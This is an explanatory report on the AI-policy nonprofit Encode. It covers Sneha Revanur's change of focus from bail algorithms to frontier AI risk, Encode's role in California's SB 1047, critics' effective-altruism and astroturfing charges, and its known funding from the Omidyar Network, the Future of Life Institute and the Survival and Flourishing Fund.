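# Encode's funding, its ties to AI-safety philanthropy, and Sneha Revanur's replies to critics

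## Encode, its change of focus, and three different accusations

Encode is an American nonprofit that lobbies for laws on artificial intelligence. Sneha Revanur founded it in the summer of 2020, when she was a 15-year-old high-school student in San Jose, California, and it was called Encode Justice until 2025. It is best known for its part in two California bills on the most powerful AI models: SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, and SB 53, which became law in 2025. Critics have called the backers of SB 1047 a front for effective altruism, a philanthropic movement with a strong interest in AI risk. Some have suspected that billionaires are secretly behind Encode, and others describe its state campaigns as partisan operations. These are different accusations, and proving one often doesn't prove another.

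### From bail algorithms to frontier AI

Revanur started with criminal justice. She had read ProPublica's investigation into an algorithm that courts across the United States used to estimate whether a defendant would reoffend. ProPublica found that the algorithm was twice as likely to wrongly predict reoffending for black defendants as for white ones. A couple of years later she came across Proposition 25, a ballot measure that would have replaced cash bail in California with a similar tool. She told the story in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Interview with Sneha Revanur, "the Greta Thunberg of AI"* (2024), reprinted on Encode Justice's *In the News* page. She ran phone banks and contacted voters with 20 or 30 other students, and the measure lost by about 13 points. Their allies included large organisations such as the American Civil Liberties Union and Human Rights Watch.

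The campaign then became a permanent organisation of high-school and college volunteers. By 2021 it had more than a dozen chapters, and its members were lobbying Congress to ban facial recognition and giving classroom talks about biased algorithms. Press profiles put the membership at 600 in the first half of 2023 and at 900 by January 2024. These figures are probably rough, since Politico reported 600 members in 30 countries, while The Williams Record, the newspaper at Revanur's college at the time, reported 600 members in 40 countries.

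Encode has since given up the volunteer model. It now describes itself as "a small advocacy team" and lists ten people, seven of them in Washington. Most of their work concerns frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models, and the handful of companies that build them. Besides SB 53, Encode lists as its successes New York's RAISE Act, an Illinois law that requires outside audits of frontier companies' safety practices, and the defeat of attempts in Congress to block state AI laws. The list also includes a federal law against deepfake pornography, which is closer to Encode's older causes.

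Encode began by working on racial bias in bail decisions and now spends much of its time on the possibility that advanced AI will cause a catastrophe. Critics who suspect that donors bought Encode's agenda will naturally point to that change, so Revanur's explanation of it is worth giving in detail.

### How Revanur explains the change

She gave her fullest account in a 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours, an organisation that publishes career advice and a podcast. In 2020, she said, she expected society to give AI systems more and more authority, and she feared that courts and other institutions would overestimate them and defer to biased or unreliable software. She now fears that society underestimates what AI will be able to do and fails to prepare.

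Friends who knew about her advocacy had tried to argue her into this view, but she said their reasoning "did not really do much to break down my cognitive walls". She changed her mind because of ChatGPT, which came out during her first year at college. Using language models every day left her "humbled" by how dismissive she had been. She now thinks that scepticism about AI's capabilities, more than any considered view about catastrophe, had kept her from taking the larger risks seriously.

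In 2023 she gave a slightly different account. Politico reported that her "aha moment" came when she read a February 2023 New York Times article about a seductive and manipulative chatbot. She also said that Encode had been "somewhat skeptical about the risks of generative AI" and that an open letter from ten youth organisations marked the point when it was "pivoting". The triggers differ between the two accounts, but the article appeared in the same academic year as ChatGPT, and both could easily have influenced her. By the Bulletin interview, she was talking about systems "slipping out of our control" and about Encode preparing for such threats without losing sight of present harms.

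Taken alone, the 2026 account is weak evidence about donors' influence. People are bad at identifying the causes of their own beliefs, and Revanur has an obvious interest in saying that nobody persuaded her. The detail about her friends could also be used against her, since it shows that people she knew were pressing the case for catastrophic risk on her before she accepted it, which a hostile reader could call cultivation. Her statements from 2023 are stronger evidence because she made them while her views were changing. At the same time, she told Politico that Encode's primary funder was the Omidyar Network, the philanthropic venture of eBay founder Pierre Omidyar. The Washington Post described the network as a major force behind critics of Big Tech. This does not exclude other donors, but it makes it less likely that donors simply bought the change in her views.

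### Effective altruists, doomers and safety money

Revanur gave her account in an interview with 80,000 Hours, which has its own connection to the dispute. William MacAskill, one of the founders of effective altruism, co-founded the organisation in 2011. According to its *Announcing our plan to become an independent organisation*, it was for years a project of the Effective Ventures group, which also housed the Centre for Effective Altruism. 80,000 Hours (2025) announced that it had become independent only in May of that year. The interviewer asked Revanur some sharp questions, but the two broadly share a worry about AI.

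Effective altruism, or EA, holds that people should use evidence and careful reasoning to do as much good as they can with their money or time. *How 'Effective Altruism' went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain* (Forlini, 2026) traces the movement to 2009, when MacAskill and Toby Ord, two Oxford philosophers, founded Giving What We Can, whose members pledge at least a tenth of their income to effective charities. Many adherents later came to believe that advanced AI could destroy humanity unless someone finds a way to control it. They took jobs in AI safety, often at the leading AI companies.

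"Doomer" is a hostile name for anyone who thinks AI may cause human extinction. It doesn't mean the same thing as "effective altruist", though people use the two interchangeably. Many people fear extinction from AI without belonging to any movement, and many effective altruists give their money to global health. Both terms have also become political insults. Forlini reports that in September 2026 the US Department of War posted the slogan "Americanism, not effective altruism", as part of a wider effort by Trump administration officials to discredit worry about AI risk.

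Safety philanthropy, the narrower and more useful term here, covers donors who pay for work on catastrophic AI risk. They include Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype; the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the dangers of advanced technology; and Coefficient Giving, a large grantmaker formerly called Open Philanthropy. Some of these donors have close ties to effective altruism, while others keep their distance from it. A group can take their money without joining the movement, and groups that share the movement's fears may have no donors at all.

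Revanur is open about moving in AI-safety circles. In the 80,000 Hours interview she described herself as "a bit of an outlier in AI safety circles", and she advised newcomers to walk around Constellation, a shared workspace for AI-safety researchers in Berkeley, and question people over lunch.

### What SB 1047 required, and what a co-sponsor does

The final text of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (SB 1047, 2024) applied to developers of models that took more than 10^26 computing operations and more than $100 million to train. Those developers would have had to write and follow a safety protocol, keep the ability to shut a model down completely, and hire an independent auditor every year from 2026. The bill would also have barred them from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of "critical harm", such as mass casualties from a biological weapon or $500 million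 of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. It would have allowed the state's Attorney General to sue.

This list helps explain why the suspicion arose. The harms in the bill are the ones that safety philanthropists pay people to study, and they are very different from those of the bail algorithms that Encode first became known for working on.

Encode was one of three co-sponsors of SB 1047. In Congress, a bill's sponsor is the legislator whose name is on it. In California, that legislator is called the author (here, Senator Scott Wiener), and a sponsor is usually an outside group. Micheli (2024), in *Frequently Asked Questions about Sponsored Bills*, explains that the sponsor brings the idea or a draft to the legislator and then argues for its passage. LeBov and Micheli (2023), in *Sponsoring a Bill in the California Legislature*, tell lobbyists that they must act as an adjunct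 to the legislator's own staff. Revanur said that as a co-sponsor Encode was "in the room for a lot of those negotiations", though she credited Wiener with the decisions.

Encode helped to write SB 1047, a bill about the companies it wants to restrain, but such involvement by advocacy groups is routine in Sacramento. *Groups as Lawmakers* (2022), a study of California bills from 1993 to 2014, found that 40% of the bills introduced listed an outside sponsor, as did more than 60% of those that became law. The arrangement was also public. *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024), the California Senate Judiciary Committee's analysis for the bill's hearing that April, lists all three co-sponsors on its first page: Encode Justice, the Center for AI Safety Action Fund and Economic Security California Action. Encode therefore had real and public influence on the text, but this does not show who, if anyone, had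 influence over Encode.

### Three claims and what would test them

Critics of Encode tend to run together three claims:

- **Funding.** Encode takes money from safety philanthropists.
- **Direction.** Those donors decide what Encode's positions are. This is the core of the word "front", which means an organisation whose positions are set by a sponsor that it does not acknowledge.
- **Deception.** Encode hides its sponsors, or passes off manufactured support as the voice of ordinary people. The usual word for this is "astroturfing".

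Grant databases and tax filings can settle the funding claim, and Encode concedes the basic point. Its website names the Future of Life Institute and the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which distributes mostly Tallinn's money, among its supporters. The records can also show how much these funders gave, when they started, and who else contributed.

The accusation that donors direct Encode is much harder to establish, because donors choose whom to fund. A philanthropist who worries about AI catastrophe will look for groups that already worry about it, so the two will hold the same opinions whether or not the donor gives orders. Agreement between Encode and its funders therefore can't show whether the funders direct it. Better evidence would be a grant agreement that required Encode to back a particular bill, or messages in which a donor told the staff what to say. A position that appeared soon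 after a large grant is also more suspicious than one that came before it. Evidence that Encode had defied a major funder on something important and carried on regardless would count against the accusation.

None of this would refute a milder version of the claim, which is that safety donors may have made Encode far more prominent than it would otherwise have been, without changing its opinions. Advocacy groups need money to hire lawyers and keep an office near the legislature. The milder claim seems a fair point about any group with wealthy supporters, but it is a complaint about unequal resources and does not make Encode a front.

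As for deception, the word "astroturfing" comes from a brand of artificial grass. *Inauthentic Authenticity* (Alloing, Fournier and colleagues, 2026), a review of research on astroturfing, repeats the standard story of the term's origin, with some doubt about its accuracy. In that story, Senator Lloyd Bentsen received a flood of letters in 1985 against a tax increase on alcohol and remarked that "a fellow from Texas can tell the difference between grass roots and Astroturf". The term now means campaigns that hide their sponsors while claiming to come from the public.

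Alloing and colleagues split this into two questions: whether the sponsor is open about its role, and whether the people who appear to support the cause are real and speaking for themselves. Friends of Glass, which presented itself as a movement of European citizens in favour of glass bottles, was not open about its sponsor. The citizens who joined were genuine, but a public relations agency ran the group for the bottle manufacturers. Amazon was openly behind its campaign against unionisation, but the tweets that supposedly came from its workers were inauthentic. Edward Walker, a sociologist who studies paid grassroots campaigns, drew the boundary in similar places in an interview with Good Authority, and added heavy payment of participants as another warning sign.

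For Encode, the relevant evidence would be an undisclosed funder, paid or scripted supporters, letters attributed to people who never wrote them, or claims to speak for a public it has not consulted. Disclosed grants, however many, are not evidence of this kind.

An example shows how the three claims differ. Suppose a retired manufacturer who loves rivers gives $50,000 to an anglers' club that is fighting a factory's discharge permit. The club opposed the permit before it had heard of him and names him on its website, and its members write to the council in their own words. Only the funding claim is true of this club. Now suppose he calls the club and tells it to drop its objection to a dam on his land, and it obeys without disclosing the call. The club is now his front, at least on dams, though its members' letters about the factory are still genuine. If the club instead refuses, but later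 runs short of volunteers and pays strangers to fill seats at the next hearing, it is astroturfing without the donor's involvement.

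## What opponents of SB 1047 said about its backers in 2024, and how Encode answered

During 2024, several opponents of SB 1047 argued that effective altruists or doomers were behind it. Most of them meant the Center for AI Safety, whose lobbying arm co-sponsored the bill with Encode. The Center is led by the AI researcher Dan Hendrycks, and in 2023 it organised a statement by hundreds of experts and industry leaders that ranked extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. These opponents hardly mentioned Encode. Dean Ball, the one prominent critic who singled it out, had a quite different complaint.

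### Whom the critics named

Ball, who writes a newsletter on AI policy, made an early version of the charge that April in an email to the blog Marginal Revolution, which published it as *Dean Ball on the new California AI bill (from my email)* (2024). As far as he could tell, legislators had written the bill "to satisfy the concerns of a small group of people" who think widespread AI threatens humanity's existence. He didn't say in the email who these people were.

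Garry Tan, the chief executive of the startup incubator Y Combinator, replied "EA just doing EA things" to a post listing the bill's supporters with ties to effective altruism (EA), including groups that Jaan Tallinn funds. Taken literally, the remark meant only that effective altruists were supporting the kind of bill they usually support. Goldman (2024) reported it in *California AI bill SB-1047 sparks fierce debate*, published in Fortune that July, but did not reproduce the list, so it is unclear whether Encode was on it. The article connects one of the bill's co-sponsors, the Center for AI Safety, to the movement's money; the center received grants from Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving). It describes Encode simply as a youth movement.

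The same month, Brandon Gorrell of Pirate Wires, an outlet that covers technology and politics, accused Hendrycks of a possible conflict of interest. Hendrycks had co-founded Gray Swan, a startup with tools for testing the safety of AI models, and SB 1047 would have required outside audits. Gorrell argued that the Center's lobbying arm had written the bill "in all but name", so Hendrycks might profit from a market he had helped create. Hendrycks replied that Gray Swan had no plans to offer the audits, and he later announced that he would divest from it. Gorrell alleged nothing similar about anyone at Encode.

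Gorrell also quoted Nathan Calvin, then a lawyer at the Center's lobbying arm and now at Encode. Calvin had said on a podcast that Senator Wiener first announced his interest in such a bill, then "approached us and the other co-sponsors for help fleshing that out". Calvin added that Wiener and his staff made the final decisions. Calvin was not a neutral source, but The Stanford Daily's *Gov. Newsom vetoes AI safety bill* (2024) similarly reports that Wiener invited Encode to help build support.

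Ball made the fullest case in August, in *The Forces Behind Scott Wiener's Steadfast Defense of SB 1047*, also published in Pirate Wires. He tried to explain why Wiener, an ambitious San Francisco politician, would stand by a bill that investors, many academics and prominent Democrats such as Nancy Pelosi opposed. He argued that California's legislators see themselves as the country's technology regulators, and that effective altruists had long had influence over Wiener. His two arguments for the second claim were of very different quality.

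The weaker one concerns housing. Wiener has championed home-building since at least 2018, and Open Philanthropy was an early funder of the pro-housing movement. It gave about $5 million in all, including $500,000 to a group that sponsored one of Wiener's housing bills. Some of Wiener's allies on housing therefore took money from the same donor, but this doesn't show that the donor shaped his opinions about AI. Ball cites no message or grant condition that would show such influence.

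Ball also argues that after ChatGPT appeared, politicians felt they had to do something about AI, and safety groups with money from effective altruists were nearly the only ones with proposals ready. The Senate then held forums with more than 150 participants, from investors to teachers' unions, and Ball thinks that hearing from them calmed politicians in Washington. He says nothing similar happened in Sacramento, where Wiener turned to Hendrycks and the Center for AI Safety, which had received nearly $10 million from Open Philanthropy. His account of how a small, well-funded movement gets an early hearing is plausible, though it is mostly a complaint about unequal access.

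Ball does not mention Encode in the article. He was trying to list the channels through which effective altruists had reached Wiener, so he had good reason to include a co-sponsor that looked like one. He may have thought Encode was independent or unimportant.

Other opponents also directed their criticism elsewhere. *The Endgame of California's Anti-AI Bill*, an August newsletter post, made the strongest claim about money, that "Doomer billionaires" were paying the salaries of the Center for AI Safety. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, one of the bill's most prominent opponents, was more polite in its formal letter to Wiener, calling his goal laudable but arguing that the bill would hinder innovation and investment.

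The published accusations were against the coalition, or against the Center for AI Safety in particular, and implicated Encode by association. None of these critics called Encode or Revanur a front, though somebody may well have done so on social media, where much of the fight took place.

### How much the association proves

SB 1047 had visible support from the AI-safety movement in the spring of 2024. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's April analysis listed 38 supporters besides the three co-sponsors. Many were AI-safety groups, including the Future of Life Institute, Redwood Research and student groups at Harvard and MIT. The list also included some startups and investors, a council of iron workers and a California branch of Indivisible, a progressive network. It was reasonable to conclude from the list that the safety movement supplied much of the bill's early support.

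Encode's argument in the same document covered testing before release, protection against hackers, limits on harmful uses and continued monitoring. Unlike the Center for AI Safety's, it did not mention extinction. But it was much closer to the Center's case than to Encode's old campaign about bail, so it would not have changed opponents' minds. CalMatters' *Sunny Gandhi*, an entry in a database of legislative testimony, shows that Gandhi, Encode's vice president of political affairs, testified for the bill on 23 April and 2 July. Hendrycks also testified on 2 July.

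Still, the third co-sponsor, Economic Security California Action, fits badly with the idea that one doctrine was behind the whole effort. It is a progressive economic group, and its argument was about monopoly. It said Amazon, Google and Microsoft controlled access to the computing power and large models that smaller companies need, and it wanted the bill to make them charge transparent prices and not favour some customers over others. The bill at that stage included such rules, along with a public computing cluster for researchers and startups, and these provisions had little to do with catastrophe. Nobody seems to have believed that the group was a front for effective altruism, so co-sponsoring a bill with the Center for AI Safety is not enough to show that an organisation was one.

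A well-known blogger in the safety movement, who follows the field closely, wrote after the veto that the Center for AI Safety was the co-sponsor he already knew. This suggests he hadn't known of Encode, which would be a little surprising if the movement controlled it. But one person's knowledge proves very little. The same blogger also joked that the economic group was not part of the movement's conspiracy, and he did not say the same of Encode.

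By September the coalition was much broader. The co-sponsors' press release, which a post on the Effective Altruism Forum quotes under the title *SB 1047 was vetoed but public commentary now can assist*, listed several large unions, the National Organization for Women and the Latino Community Foundation. It also counted more than 70 academic researchers, more than 120 employees of frontier AI companies and over 180 artists. (The release included "77% of California voters" too, which is a poll result and not an ally.)

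Ball had written in August that almost everyone relevant outside the effective altruist community opposed the bill. The September list makes that claim hard to maintain. It is much weaker evidence of who had influenced the text, since unions that endorsed the bill in its last weeks did not draft it in the spring. A critic could still believe that effective altruists had written the bill and found allies later.

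### Ball's complaint about the actors

Ball criticised Encode by name in *What Comes After SB 1047?*, published the day after the veto. He wrote that late in the campaign Encode had recruited more than a hundred members of SAG-AFTRA, the screen actors' union. By his account, these actors "did not know much about catastrophic risk from AI", and some of them dismissed the possibility altogether. He said they simply disliked AI and would support anything that hurt it.

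Ball thought members of the safety movement were mostly friendly to science and technology, but he feared that after losing they would form an "unholy alliance" with unions and campaigners against misinformation. He hoped they would instead try smaller bills, for example on transparency or whistleblower protection. SB 53, the law Encode co-sponsored a year later, covered both.

Encode does not dispute that it recruited supporters in Hollywood. The Stanford Daily reported that Encode helped coordinate a letter to Governor Newsom from 120 celebrities, including Mark Ruffalo and Shonda Rhimes. The Los Angeles Times, in *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024), reported that more than 125 entertainment figures had signed, including SAG-AFTRA's president, Fran Drescher. In her 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours, Revanur said "wrangling labour unions and Hollywood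 actors" was a good part of the work on the bill.

Ball's claim about what the actors knew is harder to check. The union sent its own letter, and *Actors union and women's groups push Gavin Newsom to sign AI safety* (2024) reports that it cited deepfake pornography and the theft of performers' likenesses. SB 1047 would have done nothing about either, which supports Ball's claim. The celebrities' letter suggests otherwise. According to Government Technology, the signatories thanked Newsom for other bills that protected artists and then urged him to sign SB 1047 because it was "about protecting everyone", so they evidently had a chance to notice that this bill was not about their own jobs. But people often sign open letters that others drafted, and Encode helped organise this one, so the wording is poor evidence of what any particular actor believed about bioweapons.

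Even if Ball was right about every signatory, he was accusing Encode of opportunism. That is hard to square with the charge that the bill's backers were a front for effective altruism, because a group that cared above all about spreading effective altruist ideas would be unlikely to recruit people who reject them. Ordinary lobbying groups also recruit actors when they need a governor's signature. Both charges could still be true, since a group could take its goal from a donor and then recruit whatever allies it could find, but anyone who makes both needs separate evidence about the donor.

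The actors already had a grievance about AI before Encode enlisted them. SAG-AFTRA, the actors' union, had gone on strike in 2023 partly over AI, and had won a rule that studios must get performers' informed consent before making digital replicas of them. Encode got the actors to support SB 1047, which did not address that grievance. One can dislike this, but the actors were real and signed under their own names.

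Revanur has since defended such alliances. She told 80,000 Hours that she was proud of the "strange bedfellows" allied for AI safety, and that Encode keeps clear internal limits on what it will support to please its partners. She also conceded that people with very different goals unite more easily against a common enemy than in favour of the same proposal. She was talking about the later fight to stop Congress from blocking state AI laws, which had an obvious enemy. The concession is awkward for SB 1047, whose supporters were supposed to want what was in the bill. If many of them mainly wanted to hit back at AI companies, Ball's criticism had some merit.

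### What Encode said at the time

Sunny Gandhi, Encode's vice president of political affairs, made most of its public replies in 2024, and he argued about the bill. In the Fortune article that carried Tan's remark, he told Goldman that he was surprised by the scale of the opposition because Encode tried to choose issues it considered "super-reasonable". Goldman quotes no response from him to the remark about effective altruism.

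His longest reply was an open letter in August to Pelosi and eight other House Democrats from California who had criticised the bill. Gandhi, in *Setting the Record Straight*, took their objections one at a time:

- They thought the science of safety testing too immature for legislation. He answered that the bill asked only for "reasonable care", and that many leading companies had already promised the White House to do such testing.
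- They feared for open-source developers, who publish their models for others to modify. He pointed out that if someone else spent more than $10 million modifying a model, responsibility would pass to that person. The shutdown requirement would apply only to models still in the original developer's control.
- They warned that companies might leave California. He replied that moving a headquarters would achieve nothing, since the bill covered any company doing business in the state.
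- They wanted legislators to deal with present harms such as deepfakes. He agreed about the harms but rejected the choice, and said that Encode worked on both.

The last answer comes closest to addressing the suspicion that Encode had swapped its old causes for the concerns of safety donors. Gandhi listed deepfake pornography, civil liberties and military AI as issues Encode was still working on. This is some evidence that Encode had kept its older agenda, though a list in a letter does not show how the staff divided their time.

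Gandhi also argued from association. He told the Democrats that their points "clearly echo talking points" from industry opponents of regulation, whether they intended this or not. That may well have been true, but politicians can agree with technology companies without taking orders from them, just as Encode can agree with its donors. Gandhi offered no more proof of influence than Encode's critics did.

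Gandhi came closest to answering the doomer label in an op-ed that month for the news site CalMatters, *California must not fall for tech industry's false choices on AI safety*. He called himself "deeply optimistic about the future of technology" and argued that his generation deserved a say because it would live with the results. After the veto, in a statement released by Senator Scott Wiener's office, he again called AI exciting but too powerful to release without safeguards. These statements show how Encode wanted to be seen, but they don't refute the label, because a person can be optimistic about technology in general and still fear a catastrophe from AI.

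After the veto, Revanur told The Stanford Daily that she was excited by "how many allies we activated", and that the Hollywood letter had told Newsom he needed to sign if he wanted to "carry forward his legacy as a progressive leader". This would not have reassured Ball, who feared that AI safety would become another left-wing cause. Revanur also said that people who love building things should not see regulation as an attack on them.

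In these replies, neither Gandhi nor Revanur discussed who funded Encode. It would be unfair to read much into that, because the critics had mostly attacked another organisation's donors, and Gandhi was answering the House Democrats' objections to the bill.

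## What grant records, tax filings and Encode's own statements show

American law lets charities keep their donors' names private, so most of the evidence about Encode's money comes from the donors. Private foundations must list their grants in their tax returns, and some AI-safety funders announce theirs online. AI-safety funders awarded or recommended about $816,000 for Encode in 2024 and 2025. None of these records shows Encode's total income.

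The earliest source is a May 2023 Politico interview in which Revanur said the Omidyar Network was Encode's main funder. InfluenceWatch, a right-of-centre website that profiles advocacy groups, cites that interview. The Washington Examiner's *Organizations with strong ties to the Left influenced AI policy*, an article about lobbying in Utah, adds two grants from 2024 tax documents. The Future of Life Institute's *2024 Grants* lists general support for Encode, and the institute's page *Encode* (2025) gives the sum. The other figures come from two Survival and Flourishing Fund announcements about Jaan Tallinn's money, *SFF-2024 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2024) and *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025).

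| Donor | Date | Sum | Safety philanthropy? | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Omidyar Network | By May 2023 | Unknown | No | Politico, cited by InfluenceWatch |
| Hopelab | 2024 | $125,000 | No | Washington Examiner |
| Heising-Simons Foundation | 2024 | $100,000 | No | Washington Examiner |
| Future of Life Institute | 2024, month unknown | $250,000 | Yes | Future of Life Institute |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) | Second half of 2024 | $50,000 recommended | Yes | Survival and Flourishing Fund |
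| SFF | 2025 | $516,000 recommended | Yes | Survival and Flourishing Fund |

The known grants for 2024 total $525,000, and 57% of that came from safety donors. The only known grant for 2025 is SFF's. These figures probably exaggerate the safety donors' share. SFF and the Future of Life Institute publish their grants, while other foundations' grants become public only through their tax returns, and the latest returns available to the Examiner were for 2024. Gifts from individuals may never become public.

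Encode must have other income, because a staff of ten probably costs more than a million dollars a year. A lobbying report that Sunny Gandhi filed in July 2025 lists $50,000 in expenses (U.S. Senate, 2025), but such reports cover only federal lobbying, normally for a single quarter. The Future of Life Institute's *2025 Grants* lists no further grants to Encode, though it covers only some of that year's awards.

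### The Omidyar Network and a fund for youth groups

Revanur gave no figure for the Omidyar Network's support. The network's list of current grants, which runs to March 2024, includes neither Encode nor March On, the progressive group that was Encode's fiscal sponsor. Their absence is consistent with Revanur's account, because the network lists earlier grants separately and also gives through intermediaries.

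The fiscal sponsorship explains part of the gap in the tax records, because a sponsored project normally files no return of its own and its income goes into the sponsor's accounts. SFF's 2024 recommendation for Encode was still payable to the March On Foundation, but by the 2025 round the recipient was Encode AI Corporation.

Omidyar money likely reached Encode in part through the Responsible Technology Youth Power Fund, which supports youth-led groups working on technology. The Omidyar Network's *First of Its Kind Fund to Power Youth Leadership in Responsible Technology* announced the fund in February 2023 with $1.5 million from eleven backers, including the network itself, Hopelab, and Prince Harry and Meghan's Archewell Foundation. Encode was an early recipient. An old Encode Justice web page carries a news story about the couple calling Revanur, and the Archewell Foundation's *Youth Leaders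 Changing the Future of Technology* describes such calls to the groups that shared the fund's $2 million.

The $125,000 from Hopelab probably also came from the Responsible Technology Youth Power Fund. The Hewlett Foundation's *Hopelab For The Responsible Technology Youth Power Fund* (2023) shows that Hopelab was the fund's fiscal sponsor, so the fund's awards would appear in tax documents as grants from Hopelab. The grant also matches the fund's largest award size, since awards ranged from $50,000 to $125,000 according to the Susan Crown Exchange's *Tech and Society General*. Encode thanks the fund on its website but doesn't mention Hopelab. This isn't proof, but treating Hopelab and the fund as two donors could count the same money twice. Archewell's support, which Encode lists separately, may be the same money as well.

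### How the Survival and Flourishing Fund chose Encode

SFF advises Tallinn on where to give. In each round, twelve evaluators estimate how much good each additional dollar would do at each applicant, and Tallinn estimates how far he should defer to each evaluator. Software then simulates many ways of delegating the decision, and Tallinn can adjust the final amounts.

Six evaluators work in the Main track, three in Fairness and three in Freedom. An applicant's total is the sum of the three tracks' recommendations, plus an amount the software calculates from the average of all the evaluators' estimates. SFF designed the system to favour projects that at least one evaluator is excited about, so an applicant doesn't need broad support.

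In 2024 Encode got $21,000 from the Freedom track, $29,000 from the average, and nothing from the other two tracks. In 2025 the Freedom track recommended $504,000 and the Main track only $12,000. Most of the tenfold increase came from a panel of three people, though Tallinn had the final say. Two of them, Nell Watson and the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, agreed to be named, and both had been on the same track in 2024. The track recommended about four times as much money in total in 2025 as in 2024, but its figure for Encode rose 24-fold, so a bigger budget doesn't explain the change. Perhaps the panel was impressed by what Encode had done since 2024, or Encode asked for more.

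The name "Freedom" is weak evidence of the panel's reasons, since SFF reports that evaluators often crossed track boundaries in 2025. Both recommendations were for general support, so SFF did not tie the money to a particular bill or campaign.

Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) also warns that some recommended grants may not be paid if Tallinn finds them too difficult or time-consuming to complete. Some applicants get an advance, called a "speculation grant", before the round ends, and SFF deducts it from the final sum. Encode's totals therefore already include the $10,000 advance in 2024 and the $234,000 advance in 2025.

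Encode had almost certainly received the 2025 advance by the time SFF announced the results. SFF put all applicants' unpaid advances at about $50,000 in total, excluding pledges to match other donations (Encode had none), and Encode's advance alone was more than four times that. Encode had yet to receive the remaining $282,000.

In 2024, the Survival and Flourishing Fund recommended $1,621,000 for the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Encode's fellow co-sponsor, including an advance of $1,120,000. The total was 32 times Encode's figure, so the critics who concentrated on the Center that year were focusing on the co-sponsor with much more of Tallinn's money. In 2025, the Action Fund's recommendation fell to $772,000, and Encode's was two-thirds as large.

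### What Encode discloses, and what its donation rule leaves out

Fortune's *A 3-person policy non-profit that worked on California's AI safety law* (2025) reported that in October 2025 Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, complained that Encode's funding was not "fully disclosed". His complaint was literally true. On its current website, Encode says it has the support of "a variety of individual donors and philanthropic foundations". It names seven institutions, including SFF and the Future of Life Institute, but gives no sums or dates and does not name the individuals. Many advocacy groups disclose less, but a reader could easily conclude from Encode's list that SFF and the We Are Family Foundation, a youth charity, were equally important.

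Encode's list of donors has changed. In October 2023, according to InfluenceWatch, Encode named the Omidyar Network, America's Promise Alliance, the We Are Family Foundation, the Princeton Prize in Race Relations and individual donors. The old Encode Justice page, which dates from mid-2023 at the earliest, also lists the youth fund and the Heising-Simons Foundation, but no safety donors. The current list includes both safety donors but not the Omidyar Network. Encode evidently added the safety donors after mid-2023, but these pages don't show exactly when.

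That date matters because of the $250,000 that the Future of Life Institute awarded Encode in 2024. The Institute put the grant page online on 1 February 2025. If the award came before the veto in September 2024, Encode may have campaigned for SB 1047 with undisclosed money from another of the bill's supporters. This is the most awkward gap for Encode. But Encode was open about the relationship itself. An undated Encode Justice homepage, written after President Biden's October 2023 order on AI, advertises a "recent joint statement with the Future of Life Institute".

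Coefficient Giving, whose grants to the Center for AI Safety were part of the 2024 criticism, appears on none of these lists. The Examiner was looking for links to wealthy liberal donors. It linked Dustin Moskovitz, the Facebook co-founder behind Coefficient, to the Secure AI Project, which worked with Encode in Utah, but did not link him to Encode itself. A large direct grant from Coefficient to Encode therefore seems unlikely, though Encode's list is not exhaustive.

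Encode also has a rule about whose money it will take. On Encode's *Donate* page it describes a "strict policy" against funding from corporations, foreign governments and executives at frontier AI companies. The rule excludes the most obvious conflicts of interest, but it leaves some others:

- **Employees.** Encode says that rank-and-file staff at all the frontier AI companies have donated, and it presents this as a sign that they want their own industry regulated. Some of these employees own valuable shares, so their gifts could be large.
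- **Pooled funds.** The Susan Crown Exchange lists Pinterest among the youth fund's later backers. A little corporate money may therefore have reached Encode indirectly, depending on when the fund paid it.
- **Investors.** Tallinn led Anthropic's $124 million funding round in 2021. He is not an executive there, so Encode can take his money without breaking its rule.

The last of these is the most serious because, if Tallinn still holds his shares, Encode's largest known donor has a financial interest in Anthropic, a competitor of OpenAI and one of the companies Encode wants to regulate. It is less clear whether that interest would lead him to support or oppose regulation. SB 1047 would have put the same duties on Anthropic as on its rivals, which is a reason for an investor to oppose it, but a company that already does a lot of safety testing might welcome a law that makes its competitors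 do the same. Tallinn has funded work on AI risk since long before Anthropic existed, and that seems to explain his grants better than his investment does. He also co-founded the Future of Life Institute, so Encode's two known safety donors are not entirely independent of each other.

### Nathan Calvin's move

Influence can also come through hiring. Nathan Calvin worked for the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, a better-funded ally of Encode, during the campaign for SB 1047, and had joined Encode by the autumn of 2025. Encode's website describes him as general counsel and vice president of state affairs, in charge of legal strategy and state policy. This is the same kind of work he did for the Action Fund.

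Calvin's move may be a better explanation than any grant in the table for why Encode has come to resemble an AI-safety group. A senior employee brings opinions and contacts to work every day, while a donor who gives general support may hear from the group only a few times a year. But the move doesn't make Encode a front for the Center, since Calvin changed employers and Encode was already co-sponsoring SB 1047 when he did. Encode also hired Seve Christian, its director of California policy, who was previously the lead legislative staffer for SB 53.

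### Which came first, the position or the money

The dates of the grants count against the idea that safety donors bought Encode's position. Revanur's views changed in 2023. In an interview with the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, she was already warning of "grave existential harms for humanity". The interview must date from that year, because in the text Encode Justice reprinted she says a 2022 White House document came out "last year". Encode's donor list in October 2023 included no safety philanthropist. By April 2024 Encode was co-sponsoring SB 1047.

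SFF's first known recommendation for Encode was a small one in the second half of 2024. The large one followed in 2025, after the veto of SB 1047 and the accusations of 2024. A grant in 2025 can't have caused Encode to support a bill in 2024. More probably, the campaign for the bill brought Encode to the attention of Tallinn's evaluators, who then recommended money for a group that already agreed with them.

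This argument has gaps. The Future of Life Institute's grant could have come in early 2024, when Encode was deciding whether to take on SB 1047, though that would still be too late to explain what Revanur said in 2023. An individual AI-safety donor could have given earlier without leaving a public record. Encode might also have adopted its position to attract money, since anyone following AI policy in 2023 could see that safety groups had rich supporters. If so, the money was slow to arrive. SFF recommended only $50,000 for Encode in the year it recommended $1.6 million for the Center's lobbying arm.

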